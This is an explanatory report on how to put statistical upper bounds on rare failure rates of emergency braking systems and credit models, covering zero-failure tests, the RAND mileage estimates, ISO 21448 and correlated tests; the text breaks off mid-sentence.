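# Bounding rare failure rates of AI systems in driving and lending

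## Failure rates, rare events and what it means to bound them

Some AI systems rarely fail but cause serious harm when they do. Examples include automatic emergency braking in cars and the statistical models that lenders use to accept or refuse borrowers. People who buy, regulate or insure these systems want to know how often the systems fail, but testing often gives a poor estimate because a test of ordinary length contains few or no rare failures. Such a test can support an upper limit on the failure rate, along with a statement of how often the method used to calculate it gives a limit that is too low.

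### Two systems and the ways they fail

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to monitor the road ahead and brakes when it detects an imminent collision. It can fail by braking too late or not at all (missed activation), or by braking when no collision is imminent (false activation). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) that, in preliminary tests, the systems in model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, a 2026 article in the trucking press, drivers describe false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a curve.

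Both kinds of failure have to be defined before they can be counted. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines each of them in US law. This federal regulation is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029, though NHTSA has proposed a two-year delay. A car fails the collision tests if it touches the vehicle or the pedestrian dummy in front of it. It fails the false activation test if automatic braking raises the peak deceleration by 0.25 g or more above what the driver's own braking would produce (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). These definitions give odd results in borderline cases. A car that slows from 50 km/h to 5 km/h before touching the pedestrian dummy fails, even though it lost 90% of its speed. Unnecessary automatic braking at 0.2 g doesn't count as a failure.

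A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, which lenders commonly define as falling 90 days behind on payments. A lender that relies on the model can approve an applicant who then defaults, or refuse one who would have repaid. The lender's records don't show the second error, because no loan was made. The model can also be wrong about many loans at once, for instance if its developers fitted it to data from boom years and a recession follows. Each of the first two errors costs one lender or one applicant a limited sum, but errors across many loans at once can cause the lender to fail.

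### From a count to a rate

A system's failure rate is the probability of a specified failure per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use that the failure count covers. According to Land Line, an NHTSA investigation into certain Freightliner trucks involved 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, in some cases to a complete stop in the travel lane. Turning that count into a rate would require the number of miles those trucks drove and an estimate of how many drivers had a false activation but didn't complain.

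Different failures of one device can have different natural exposures. A false activation can happen on any mile of any trip, so miles suit it. A missed activation can only happen when a collision is imminent, so its natural exposure is the number of such moments, which engineers call demands. Suppose that a car meets one demand every 100,000 miles and that its braking system misses one demand in 20. Missed activations then occur once in 2 million miles. If false activations occur once in 500,000 miles, the system brakes for nothing four times as often as it fails to brake when needed, even though "one in 20" sounds far worse than "one in 500,000". (These numbers are invented.)

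Road deaths show how changing the unit changes a real rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, based on about 3,324 billion miles of driving. The table converts this rate, assuming that a private car travels 12,000 miles a year and a taxi travels 60,000.

| Exposure | Miles | Expected deaths at the 2025 rate |
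|---|---|---|
| One mile | 1 | 0.000000011 |
| One private car, one year | 12,000 | 0.00013 (one per 7,600 car-years) |
| One taxi, one year | 60,000 | 0.00066 (one per 1,500 taxi-years) |
| Fleet of one million private cars, one year | 12 billion | 132 |

The risk per mile is the same in all four rows. Someone who compared the taxi with the private car by the year would conclude that the taxi is five times as deadly, and someone who looked only at the first row might conclude that there is no risk. The last row gives an expected number of deaths, which is more useful than a probability because a fleet of that size will almost certainly see a death in the year.

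Safety targets can cause the same confusion. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a failure threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. A robot that moves 600 items an hour and just meets its threshold fails about once every 17 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the robot drops a parcel or crushes a hand, and the rate does not distinguish between these failures.

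A failure rate also belongs to a particular pattern of use. The operating distribution is the set of frequencies with which situations occur in real use: how much of the driving happens at night, how many applicants are self-employed. He and colleagues build it into their definition. In slightly simplified notation, the failure rate is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$$

where $x$ is a scenario, $P$ is the distribution of scenarios in operation, and $f(x)$ equals 1 if the scenario ends unsafely and 0 if it doesn't. In words, $R$ is the share of scenarios that end badly, with each kind of scenario weighted by how often it comes up. Take a braking system that misses one demand in 1,000 by day and one in 50 in the dark. If 10% of demands come in the dark, it misses 0.29% of them overall. Sell the same car to people who drive more at night, so that 40% of demands come in the dark, and the figure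 is 0.86%. Nobody has touched the software. To complicate things further, the system's own behaviour partly shapes $P$, since a car that brakes sharply changes what the driver behind it does.

NHTSA estimates that state traffic death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Roads, speeds, vehicles and drivers all differ between the two states, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. A self-driving car with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would be well below the national average but have nearly twice Rhode Island's rate. The benchmark rate, with which a system is compared, therefore has to come from the same kind of driving as the system's own record.

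### An estimate and a bound

Suppose a braking system passes all 100 of its trials. The obvious estimate of its failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is 0. Statisticians call this a point estimate, a single best guess from the data. Although 0 is the exact failure rate in those 100 trials, the system's true rate is almost certainly higher, because nearly all machines sometimes fail.

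A clean record is evidence against the failure rates that would make it surprising. If the true rate were 1%, 100 independent trials would all pass about 37% of the time, so a clean record is almost no evidence against 1%. At a true rate of 2%, they would all pass 13% of the time, and at 3% the chance drops just below 5%. If 5% is the agreed cut-off for "too surprising", the data rule out rates of 3% and more, and 3% (2.95%, to be exact) is the 95% upper confidence bound. The next section derives the general formula. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems and reminds its users that "a bound is not a measurement". The true rate could be 2% or one in a billion, and we can't tell which from 100 clean trials.

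The 95% confidence level describes the method. If testers repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh data, the computed bound will fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system fails less than 3% of the time.

If a factory makes 1,000 braking systems, each with a true failure rate of 4%, and each goes through 100 trials, about 17 will pass every trial by luck. For those 17, the method gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which is false. The other 983 fail at least once, so their bounds are above 4% and therefore correct. The method is wrong for about 1.7% of the systems, which is within its allowed error rate of 5%. Yet it is wrong for every system with a clean record. Calculating the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below some level requires knowing something about the factory before the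 test. Statisticians express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the results come in.

The 95% confidence level also accounts only for random sampling error. As Srivastava notes of the failure-free case, the calculation assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the operating distribution. A hundred runs at the same dummy on the same dry afternoon meet neither condition, and no confidence level corrects for that.

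### How rare the failures are

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the latest official figure for US roads, an early estimate of 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026. That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 98 million miles. This rate should be compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025 rather than the 1.10 for that full year, because the second half of a year tends to be deadlier. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit organisation, gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months, about a tenth higher than NHTSA's. Definitions alone can change a benchmark by that much. NHTSA, for example, counts a death only if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. A claim that a self-driving system is 5% safer than human drivers should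 therefore state which count it uses as the benchmark.

Defaults are far more common. In a given year, a lender might expect roughly one in 1,000 to one in 100 of its borrowers with good credit to default, and one in 20 to one in five of those with poor credit. These rates vary a great deal with the type of loan and the state of the economy. A lender with 50,000 ordinary customers therefore sees defaults every week and can measure their frequency quite well. The rare event in lending is a year in which defaults across the whole portfolio reach several times the forecast, and a bank may have usable records of only two or three such years.

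AI developers usually report accuracy as the percentage of test cases a system gets right, such as 95% or 99%. On a test set of 10,000 images, one more mistake changes the score by 0.01 percentage points, so the test can't measure differences smaller than one in 10,000. The road death rate, about one per 100 million miles, is roughly 10,000 times smaller than that.

Even that comparison makes the accuracy figure look better than it is, because it treats one image as equivalent to one mile. A car that takes two minutes to cover a mile and analyses ten images a second analyses 1,200 images per mile. At 99.9% accuracy per image, it would make more than one mistake per mile on average. Nearly all of these mistakes are harmless, because the next image, a tenth of a second later, usually corrects them. The harm comes from rare runs of mistakes that persist while a pedestrian is crossing, and accuracy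 per image is almost no help in estimating how often those happen.

### What an average leaves out

Tail risk is the risk from improbable outcomes with severe consequences, which lie in the thin far end, or tail, of a probability distribution. Two credit models can have the same accuracy but very different tails. Suppose each makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, so both are 99.9% accurate. The first model's mistakes cost one dollar each. The second model's mistakes also cost one dollar each, except for one that costs a billion dollars. The average loss per decision is a tenth of a cent for the first model and about 1,000 dollars for the second.

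Averaging the losses instead of the mistakes would reveal the difference, if anyone could observe the true average. Srivastava writes the expected loss from a failure as a product: the probability of the failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. With one billion-dollar loss per million uses the product is 1,000 dollars per use. Now watch the system for 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing no such loss is

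$$(1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

so about nine times in ten the record shows an average loss of zero. About 9% of the time it shows one event, and the average loss comes out at 10,000 dollars per use. The true figure of 1,000 never appears. An honest accountant with complete books will be either far too calm or far too alarmed, and much more often too calm.

Financial measures designed for rare, large losses face the same difficulty. The best known is value at risk, the loss that a business will exceed only with some small stated probability. For these 100,000 uses, the operator's value at risk is zero if that probability is set at 10%, and one billion dollars if it is set at 5%. Both figures depend on how likely the billion-dollar loss is, which the operator has no data to estimate. Srivastava therefore wants such figures only where there is a defensible loss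 distribution. Elsewhere he asks for a stress scenario, a severe but plausible event worked through without any claim about its probability. That seems right, although a lender can't work out how much to pay to avoid an event without some idea of its probability.

Failures that tend to occur together make very high totals more likely without changing the average. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans, each with a 2% chance of default, for an expected 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the total will nearly always be between 160 and 240, and 400 is practically impossible. Now suppose the chance of default is 6.5% in one year out of ten, when there is a recession, and 1.5% in other years. The long-run average is still 2%, but a recession year would have about 650 defaults. In a validation sample drawn from nine ordinary years, a model that predicts a 2% default rate would appear to overstate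 the risk.

He and colleagues use the phrase "curse of rarity" for the underlying problem, that most of the available data carry little information about the events that matter. Counting failures in more ordinary use is one way around it, and often a hopelessly slow one. The evidence that can inform a bound includes:

- failure-free tests, where the length of the clean record sets the bound
- track tests of chosen situations, and the defect complaints that owners file afterwards
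- crash records from vehicles on public roads, set against a benchmark rate for human drivers
- simulations that generate failures more often than reality does and then correct for having done so
- near misses, events that came measurably close to a failure, from which one can extrapolate to the failure itself
- prior evidence about the system or others like it, combined with the new test results
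- loan records, including those with very few defaults, and what can be inferred about the applicants whom the lender turned away

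## How many failure-free trials a bound needs

The one-line calculation that gives a 2.95% bound for 100 failure-free trials can also tell a tester how many such trials she needs for the bound she wants. The number is about three divided by the bound. Bounding the rate of road deaths this way takes hundreds of millions of miles without a death, and showing that aircraft software meets its targets would take longer than anyone can test.

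### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails in one trial. It gets through one trial with probability $1-p$, through two independent trials with probability $(1-p)^2$, and through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

At any higher rate a clean record would be less likely still, so the solution is the upper confidence bound. Solving for the number of trials gives

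$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Bounding the failure rate at one in 10 takes 29 failure-free trials, one in 100 takes 299, and one in 1,000 takes 2,995, all rounded up to whole trials.

These counts are close to 30, 300 and 3,000 because $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. So $n \approx 3/p$, or equivalently $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. It slightly overstates the number of trials needed.

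Halving the bound doubles the number of failure-free trials needed, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half. The 3 used for 95% confidence becomes 4.6 at 99%, 2.3 at 90% and 0.7 at 50%.

A lender can apply the rule to its own decisions. If its staff re-examine a random sample of 300 automated refusals and find none where the model used another person's credit file, the lender can say with 95% confidence that such mix-ups account for less than 1% of refusals. If it refuses 100,000 people a year, it could still be using the wrong person's file for nearly 1,000 of them.

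The 5% caps only the chance that a system that fails too often will pass. A zero-failure test also very often rejects systems that are reliable enough. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and the test rejects even a system that fails a tenth as often about a quarter of the time.

### When a failure occurs

A test that tolerates a failure or two is fairer to good systems, but it has to be longer. The calculation uses the expected number of failures, $\lambda$, which is the failure rate times the exposure. When failures are rare and exposure is long, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution very closely, and the bound after $k$ failures is the $\lambda$ that solves

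$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

With no failures this reduces to $e^{-\lambda} = 0.05$, so $\lambda = 2.996$, which is the rule of three again. With one failure the equation is $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05$, and solving it numerically gives $\lambda = 4.744$. With two failures, $\lambda = 6.296$. Dividing $\lambda$ by the exposure gives a bound on the failure rate, so one failure in 100 trials gives a bound of about 4.7%.

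Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use the same condition to plan road tests of automatic emergency braking. They note that it assumes that two failures practically never happen at once, that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the distance driven, and that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The next section covers trials that violate the last assumption.

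The table shows how many more trials each tolerated failure requires, and what benefit it brings, for a failure-rate limit of 1%. The trial counts come from the exact binomial calculation.

| Failures allowed | Expected failures at the limit | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
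| 1 | 4.744 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.296 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Allowing one failure lengthens the test by 58%, but it raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92% for a system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. A system with half the limit's failure rate still fails the test more often than it passes, and reliably distinguishing it from a system at the limit would take a far longer test.

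### Why the tester can't simply carry on

Suppose a car maker wants to show that false activations occur less than once per million miles. It plans to drive 2.996 million miles without one, but at 2 million the car brakes for a shadow. Someone proposes extending the test to 4.744 million miles and accepting the system if there is no second false activation. That distance is correct for a test that allows one failure, but this test was planned to allow none.

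Extending the test raises the error rate because it gives the system a second way to pass. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of reaching 2.996 million miles without a failure. It also has a 15% chance of failing exactly once in that distance, and then a 17.4% chance of driving the remaining 1.748 million miles without another failure, which adds 2.6 percentage points. The real error rate is therefore 7.6%. If the car maker would also extend the test to 6.296 million miles after a second failure, the error rate becomes 9.4%. With no limit on extensions, a system exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually, although it may take a very long time.

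For this reason, Betschinske and colleagues treat a failure during a zero-failure test as final. Depending on how serious the failure was, the engineers modify the system and start a new test from zero. Restarting leaves another loophole, because if the modification doesn't lower the failure rate, a system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 23% chance of passing at least one in five attempts.

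A tester can keep the option of continuing after a failure if she plans for it in advance. The simplest way is to split the 5% equally between a pass with no failures and a pass with one. The required distances are then 3.69 million and 5.57 million miles. She drives 23% further if there are no failures, but can validly continue to the longer distance if there is one.

Sequential tests extend this idea. The best known, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, repeatedly compares how well the data fit an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, and stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other. Betschinske and colleagues find that its main benefit is that testing can continue after failures. At a 1% error rate, it could need fewer miles than the fixed test only if the tester accepted about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

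Newer methods give bounds that hold no matter when the tester stops. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use one in a tool for estimating how often a program fails. In their example, a fault can occur only on inputs that make up 0.57% of normal use, so almost all random test runs reveal nothing about it. The tool proves by logic that the program is safe on the other 99.43% and spends its test runs on the remainder. In their experiments on programs of this type, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. It relies on knowing the distribution of inputs and reasoning about the program's branches, which would be hard for a neural network that reads camera images.

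### Miles needed to compare a car with human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied these methods to self-driving cars. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To illustrate the distances, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

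They first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles, which would take the imagined fleet 12.5 years. (With NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, it would be 294 million miles.) At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years without a death. By the rule of three, that record bounds their death rate at 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Later driverless fleets have driven much further, as the section on their crash records describes.

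Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound because it assumes nobody dies in the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80% chance.

The second calculation allows for deaths and asks how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. If $x$ people die, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{x}$, so a 95% confidence interval reaches $1.96\sqrt{x}$ either side of it. As a share of the count, that is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives

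$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96 \text{ deaths}$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. The number of deaths needed grows with the square of the precision, so measuring the rate to within 5% instead of 20% would take 16 times as many deaths, about 1,540, and 141 billion miles.

Finally, they asked how far the cars must drive to show that they are better than human drivers, if they really are 20% better. The first answer is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause 54 deaths over that distance, and the cars would cause about 43 on average. The difference is statistically significant only if the cars cause no more than about 43 deaths. Half the time they will cause more by chance, so the test has a 50% chance of showing that they are better, which statisticians call 50% power.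 Raising the power to 80% takes 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years.

The distance needed rises steeply as the cars get closer to human performance. For cars that are only 5% better, it is 215 billion miles. The same calculations for injuries and crashes give much smaller numbers:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
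| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures treat the human rate as known and fixed, which Kalra and Paddock give reasons to doubt. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for this uncertainty would lengthen the tests.

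A more lenient standard would reduce the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which requires showing only that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. If that margin is 10% and the cars are actually 20% better, their formula gives about 5 billion miles at 80% power instead of 11.3 billion. But a regulator using this test would sometimes approve cars that are slightly more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

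*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the later journal version of the study, gives the same mileages but adds another reason to think they are optimistic. Developers will change the cars during a test that lasts for years, so the early miles will have been driven by an outdated version. The article also discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and states that neither he nor Google influenced the work. Anyone can check the results with a calculator.

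### The stopping rule in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 gives car makers a rule for deciding how far to drive in tests. It is an international standard about harm from systems that work as designed but misread the situation. An annex applies the rule to automatic emergency braking, and Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps.

The hazard is a false activation, because the car behind may run into the one that brakes. As the acceptable rate, the example takes the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which comes from dividing the number of such collisions in a year by the total distance driven. The company then drives, without a single false activation, a distance of

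$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

where $A$ is the acceptable rate and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit. If drivers cause one rear-end collision per million miles (an invented figure) and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the distance is 3 million miles. This is the Poisson bound for zero failures. With $A$ set to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives RAND's 275 million miles.

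Betschinske and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the chance of a wrong pass, as this report does, but the standard's own equation uses it for the confidence level. An engineer who enters 0.95 for $\alpha$ in the formula above will stop after 51,000 miles instead of 3 million.

The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in the standard's example at 67%, at which a system that fails at exactly the acceptable rate passes one time in three. They say that going from 67% to 99% would multiply the required distance by 4.6, but the formula gives 4.2. A factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting level of 63%, at which the required distance is one divided by the acceptable rate.

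Most false activations don't lead to a collision, so treating each one as a collision is strict. The standard lets engineers divide the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that a false activation causes harm. Suppose that another car is close behind in one case out of five, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten of those cases, and that half of those collisions are bad enough to count. One false activation in 100 then causes harm. The acceptable rate of false activations rises from one per million miles to one per 10,000, and the distance to be driven without a false activation falls from 3 million miles to 30,000. This reduction depends on three estimated probabilities, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in them.

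For self-driving cars, the rule requires test distances that no company could cover. A draft of another document, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves in some conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance systems, so its advice can't have come from this rule.

### One failure in a billion hours

Specialists in aircraft software had reached the same impasse two decades before RAND. Their usual target was one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

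Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single test unit. For comparison, RAND's 275 million miles take 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. At that speed, human driving causes about 270 deaths per billion hours.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made the case with a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. They calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They wrote that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten to be tested.

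Engineers can extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as they find and repair faults, but reaching a very low rate this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli did this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 in a million billion per input. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

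Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairing faults improves reliability less and less. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In the testing of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem.

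Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real use and that testers can run much faster than real time. These need far less testing. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would expect to reach the first failure in 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also determine whether each answer was correct. For a loan, that can mean waiting years to see whether the borrower repays, so a credit model may not qualify even though a computer can run it on a million old applications in minutes.

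These arguments concern only statistical testing, and their arithmetic still holds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends such testing, most strongly for systems with the strictest safety requirements. The standard also acknowledges that the testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How much prior knowledge and milder crashes help

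The RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of a car and counts each kind of harm separately. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, attacked the study at length on these grounds, arguing mainly that fatal and milder crashes are correlated. A car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and ordinary crashes are common enough to measure. By the website's figures, human drivers had 56 injury crashes per 100 million miles in 2015, so 5.4 million miles without one would show that a car has a lower rate.

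That does show something about injuries, but inferring deaths from it requires the share of injury crashes that are fatal, which for human drivers was about one in 54. Suppose a self-driving fleet has a fifth of the human rate of injury crashes, or 11 per 100 million miles. It also has a lower rate of fatal crashes unless more than 9% of its injury crashes are fatal. Ruling that out from the fleet's own record takes about 33 injury crashes without a death. At its rate, the fleet would have to drive about 290 million miles to have that many, the same distance it would need if it counted only fatal crashes.

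So counting milder crashes reduces the miles needed only if the share of crashes that are fatal comes from another source. A car could have far fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more fatal ones, although Driverless Future describes this as hard to imagine. Human drivers usually brake before they hit something, if only at the last moment, whereas a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian doesn't brake at all. If a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes but each is six times as likely to kill, its rate of fatal crashes is 20% higher. Evidence about impact speeds could settle whether this happens, and collecting it would take far fewer miles than counting deaths.

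A smaller criticism on the website is correct. RAND counted deaths, but one crash can kill several people, and the statistical model assumes that events practically never happen two at once. Fatal crashes are therefore the better unit. There were 1.03 per 100 million miles in 2015, which raises the required distance to 291 million miles. According to the website, society also won't tolerate self-driving cars that are merely as safe as the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If so, the benchmark should be stricter, which would make the test even longer.

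Prior knowledge can shorten a test more substantially. Developers have results from tracks, simulators and earlier models before a car reaches the road, and ISO 21448 permits a shorter distance based on "expert knowledge with similar systems". Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for converting such knowledge into miles. They also warn that a small software change can make an earlier system a poor guide to the new one. A later section covers the Bayesian methods that make the conversion explicit. Using prior knowledge is consistent with the view of Kalra and Paddock, who conclude that test driving alone is insufficient and call for additional methods.

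Driverless Future's last major objection is that a self-driving car's failure rate isn't constant. When one car crashes, the developer can correct the software in every car or take the whole fleet off the road. Taking the fleet off the road limits the harm if the first estimate was too optimistic. Correcting the software makes the statistics harder. If RAND's imagined fleet received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death would bound that version's death rate at roughly 150 times the human rate. Adding up the months gives a useful bound only if we assume that no update made the car more dangerous.

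## When the test differs from real operation

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate after 10,000 failure-free runs. This bound assumes that the runs are independent, that each situation is as common in the test as in real use, and that customers get the same system the engineers tested. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the correct bound can be ten or fifty times higher, and engineers can't detect the error from the failure-free results alone.

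### Runs that repeat one another

Suppose an engineer tests a braking system in a simulator with 100 scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. She runs 100 variants of each, slightly changing details such as the child's speed or the van's position, and all 10,000 runs pass. Variants of one scenario tend to pass or fail together, so she learns less from the later ones than from the first.

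Statisticians express this tendency as a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. With $m$ variants per scenario, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 1 is a run's own variance, and the second term adds its covariance with the other $m-1$ variants of its scenario. Dividing the number of runs by $D$ gives the effective sample size. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs carry as much information as about 198 independent ones, and the 95% bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

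| Scenarios × variants | Correlation | Effective sample size | 95% bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.05 | 1,681 | 0.18% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 × 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.5 | 1,818 | 0.16% |

Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when there are many variants. Adding more variants hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, a million variants of each scenario would raise the effective sample size from 198 to 200. Writing ten times as many scenarios, with a tenth as many variants of each, would raise it to 1,818.

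The design effect is a formula for variances, so applying it to a clean test is an approximation. It works well if a few scenarios are bad and the system fails in half the variants of each bad one, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. A hundred clean scenarios then bound the share of bad scenarios at 2.95% and the overall failure rate at half that, or 1.5%. If failure rates vary smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.6% on the overall failure rate.

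A test with no failures also gives no estimate of the correlation, because the engineer has no pattern of failures to examine. She can estimate it from an earlier version's failures, or assume a correlation of 1 and count scenarios instead of runs. Assuming a correlation of 1 is the cautious choice, and in this example it only doubles the bound.

She should still run variants of each scenario. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight openly available autopilots, most of which could pass a hard version of a manoeuvre and then fail an easier one. Passing one version of a scenario is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass the others.

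### Failures that come in bursts

On a road, one run follows another, and a failure in one run can make a failure in the next more likely. The car may stay in the fog that caused the first failure, or an error may corrupt the software's memory. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao represent this with a simple model that the statistician Jerome Klotz proposed in 1973. Its two parameters are $x$, the overall probability that a run fails, and $\lambda$, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the runs are independent, and if it is larger, failures cluster.

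In this model a burst of failures lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ runs on average. A clean record limits how often bursts start, so for rare failures the bound on $x$ is approximately

$$x \approx \frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

With 10,000 clean runs and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the bound is 0.06%, twice the usual figure. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, bursts last 100 runs and the bound is about 3%.

Since the tester doesn't know $\lambda$, Salako and Zhao ask how much confidence she can justify if she only suspects that it is high. In one example, she starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. As the system passes more tests without failing, her justified confidence rises at first and eventually falls. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a one-in-22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests.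 If it passes them all, the more likely explanation is that the tests are too easy or that the equipment doesn't record failures (a later section covers misrecorded failures). A few isolated failures can justify more confidence than none, because they show that the tests don't all share one result.

This result comes from the most pessimistic prior that fits the tester's stated beliefs. A less pessimistic prior would delay the fall or remove it, but the effect is still large enough to call for care. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Loans also default in clusters, and the section on loan records covers the models lenders use for this.

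### Situations in the wrong proportions

Suppose a braking system fails on one demand in 1,000 when a low sun shines into its camera, and on one in a million otherwise. Low sun accounts for 0.1% of the demands in the test but 1% in real use, perhaps because the test drivers started work at nine. The failure rates are

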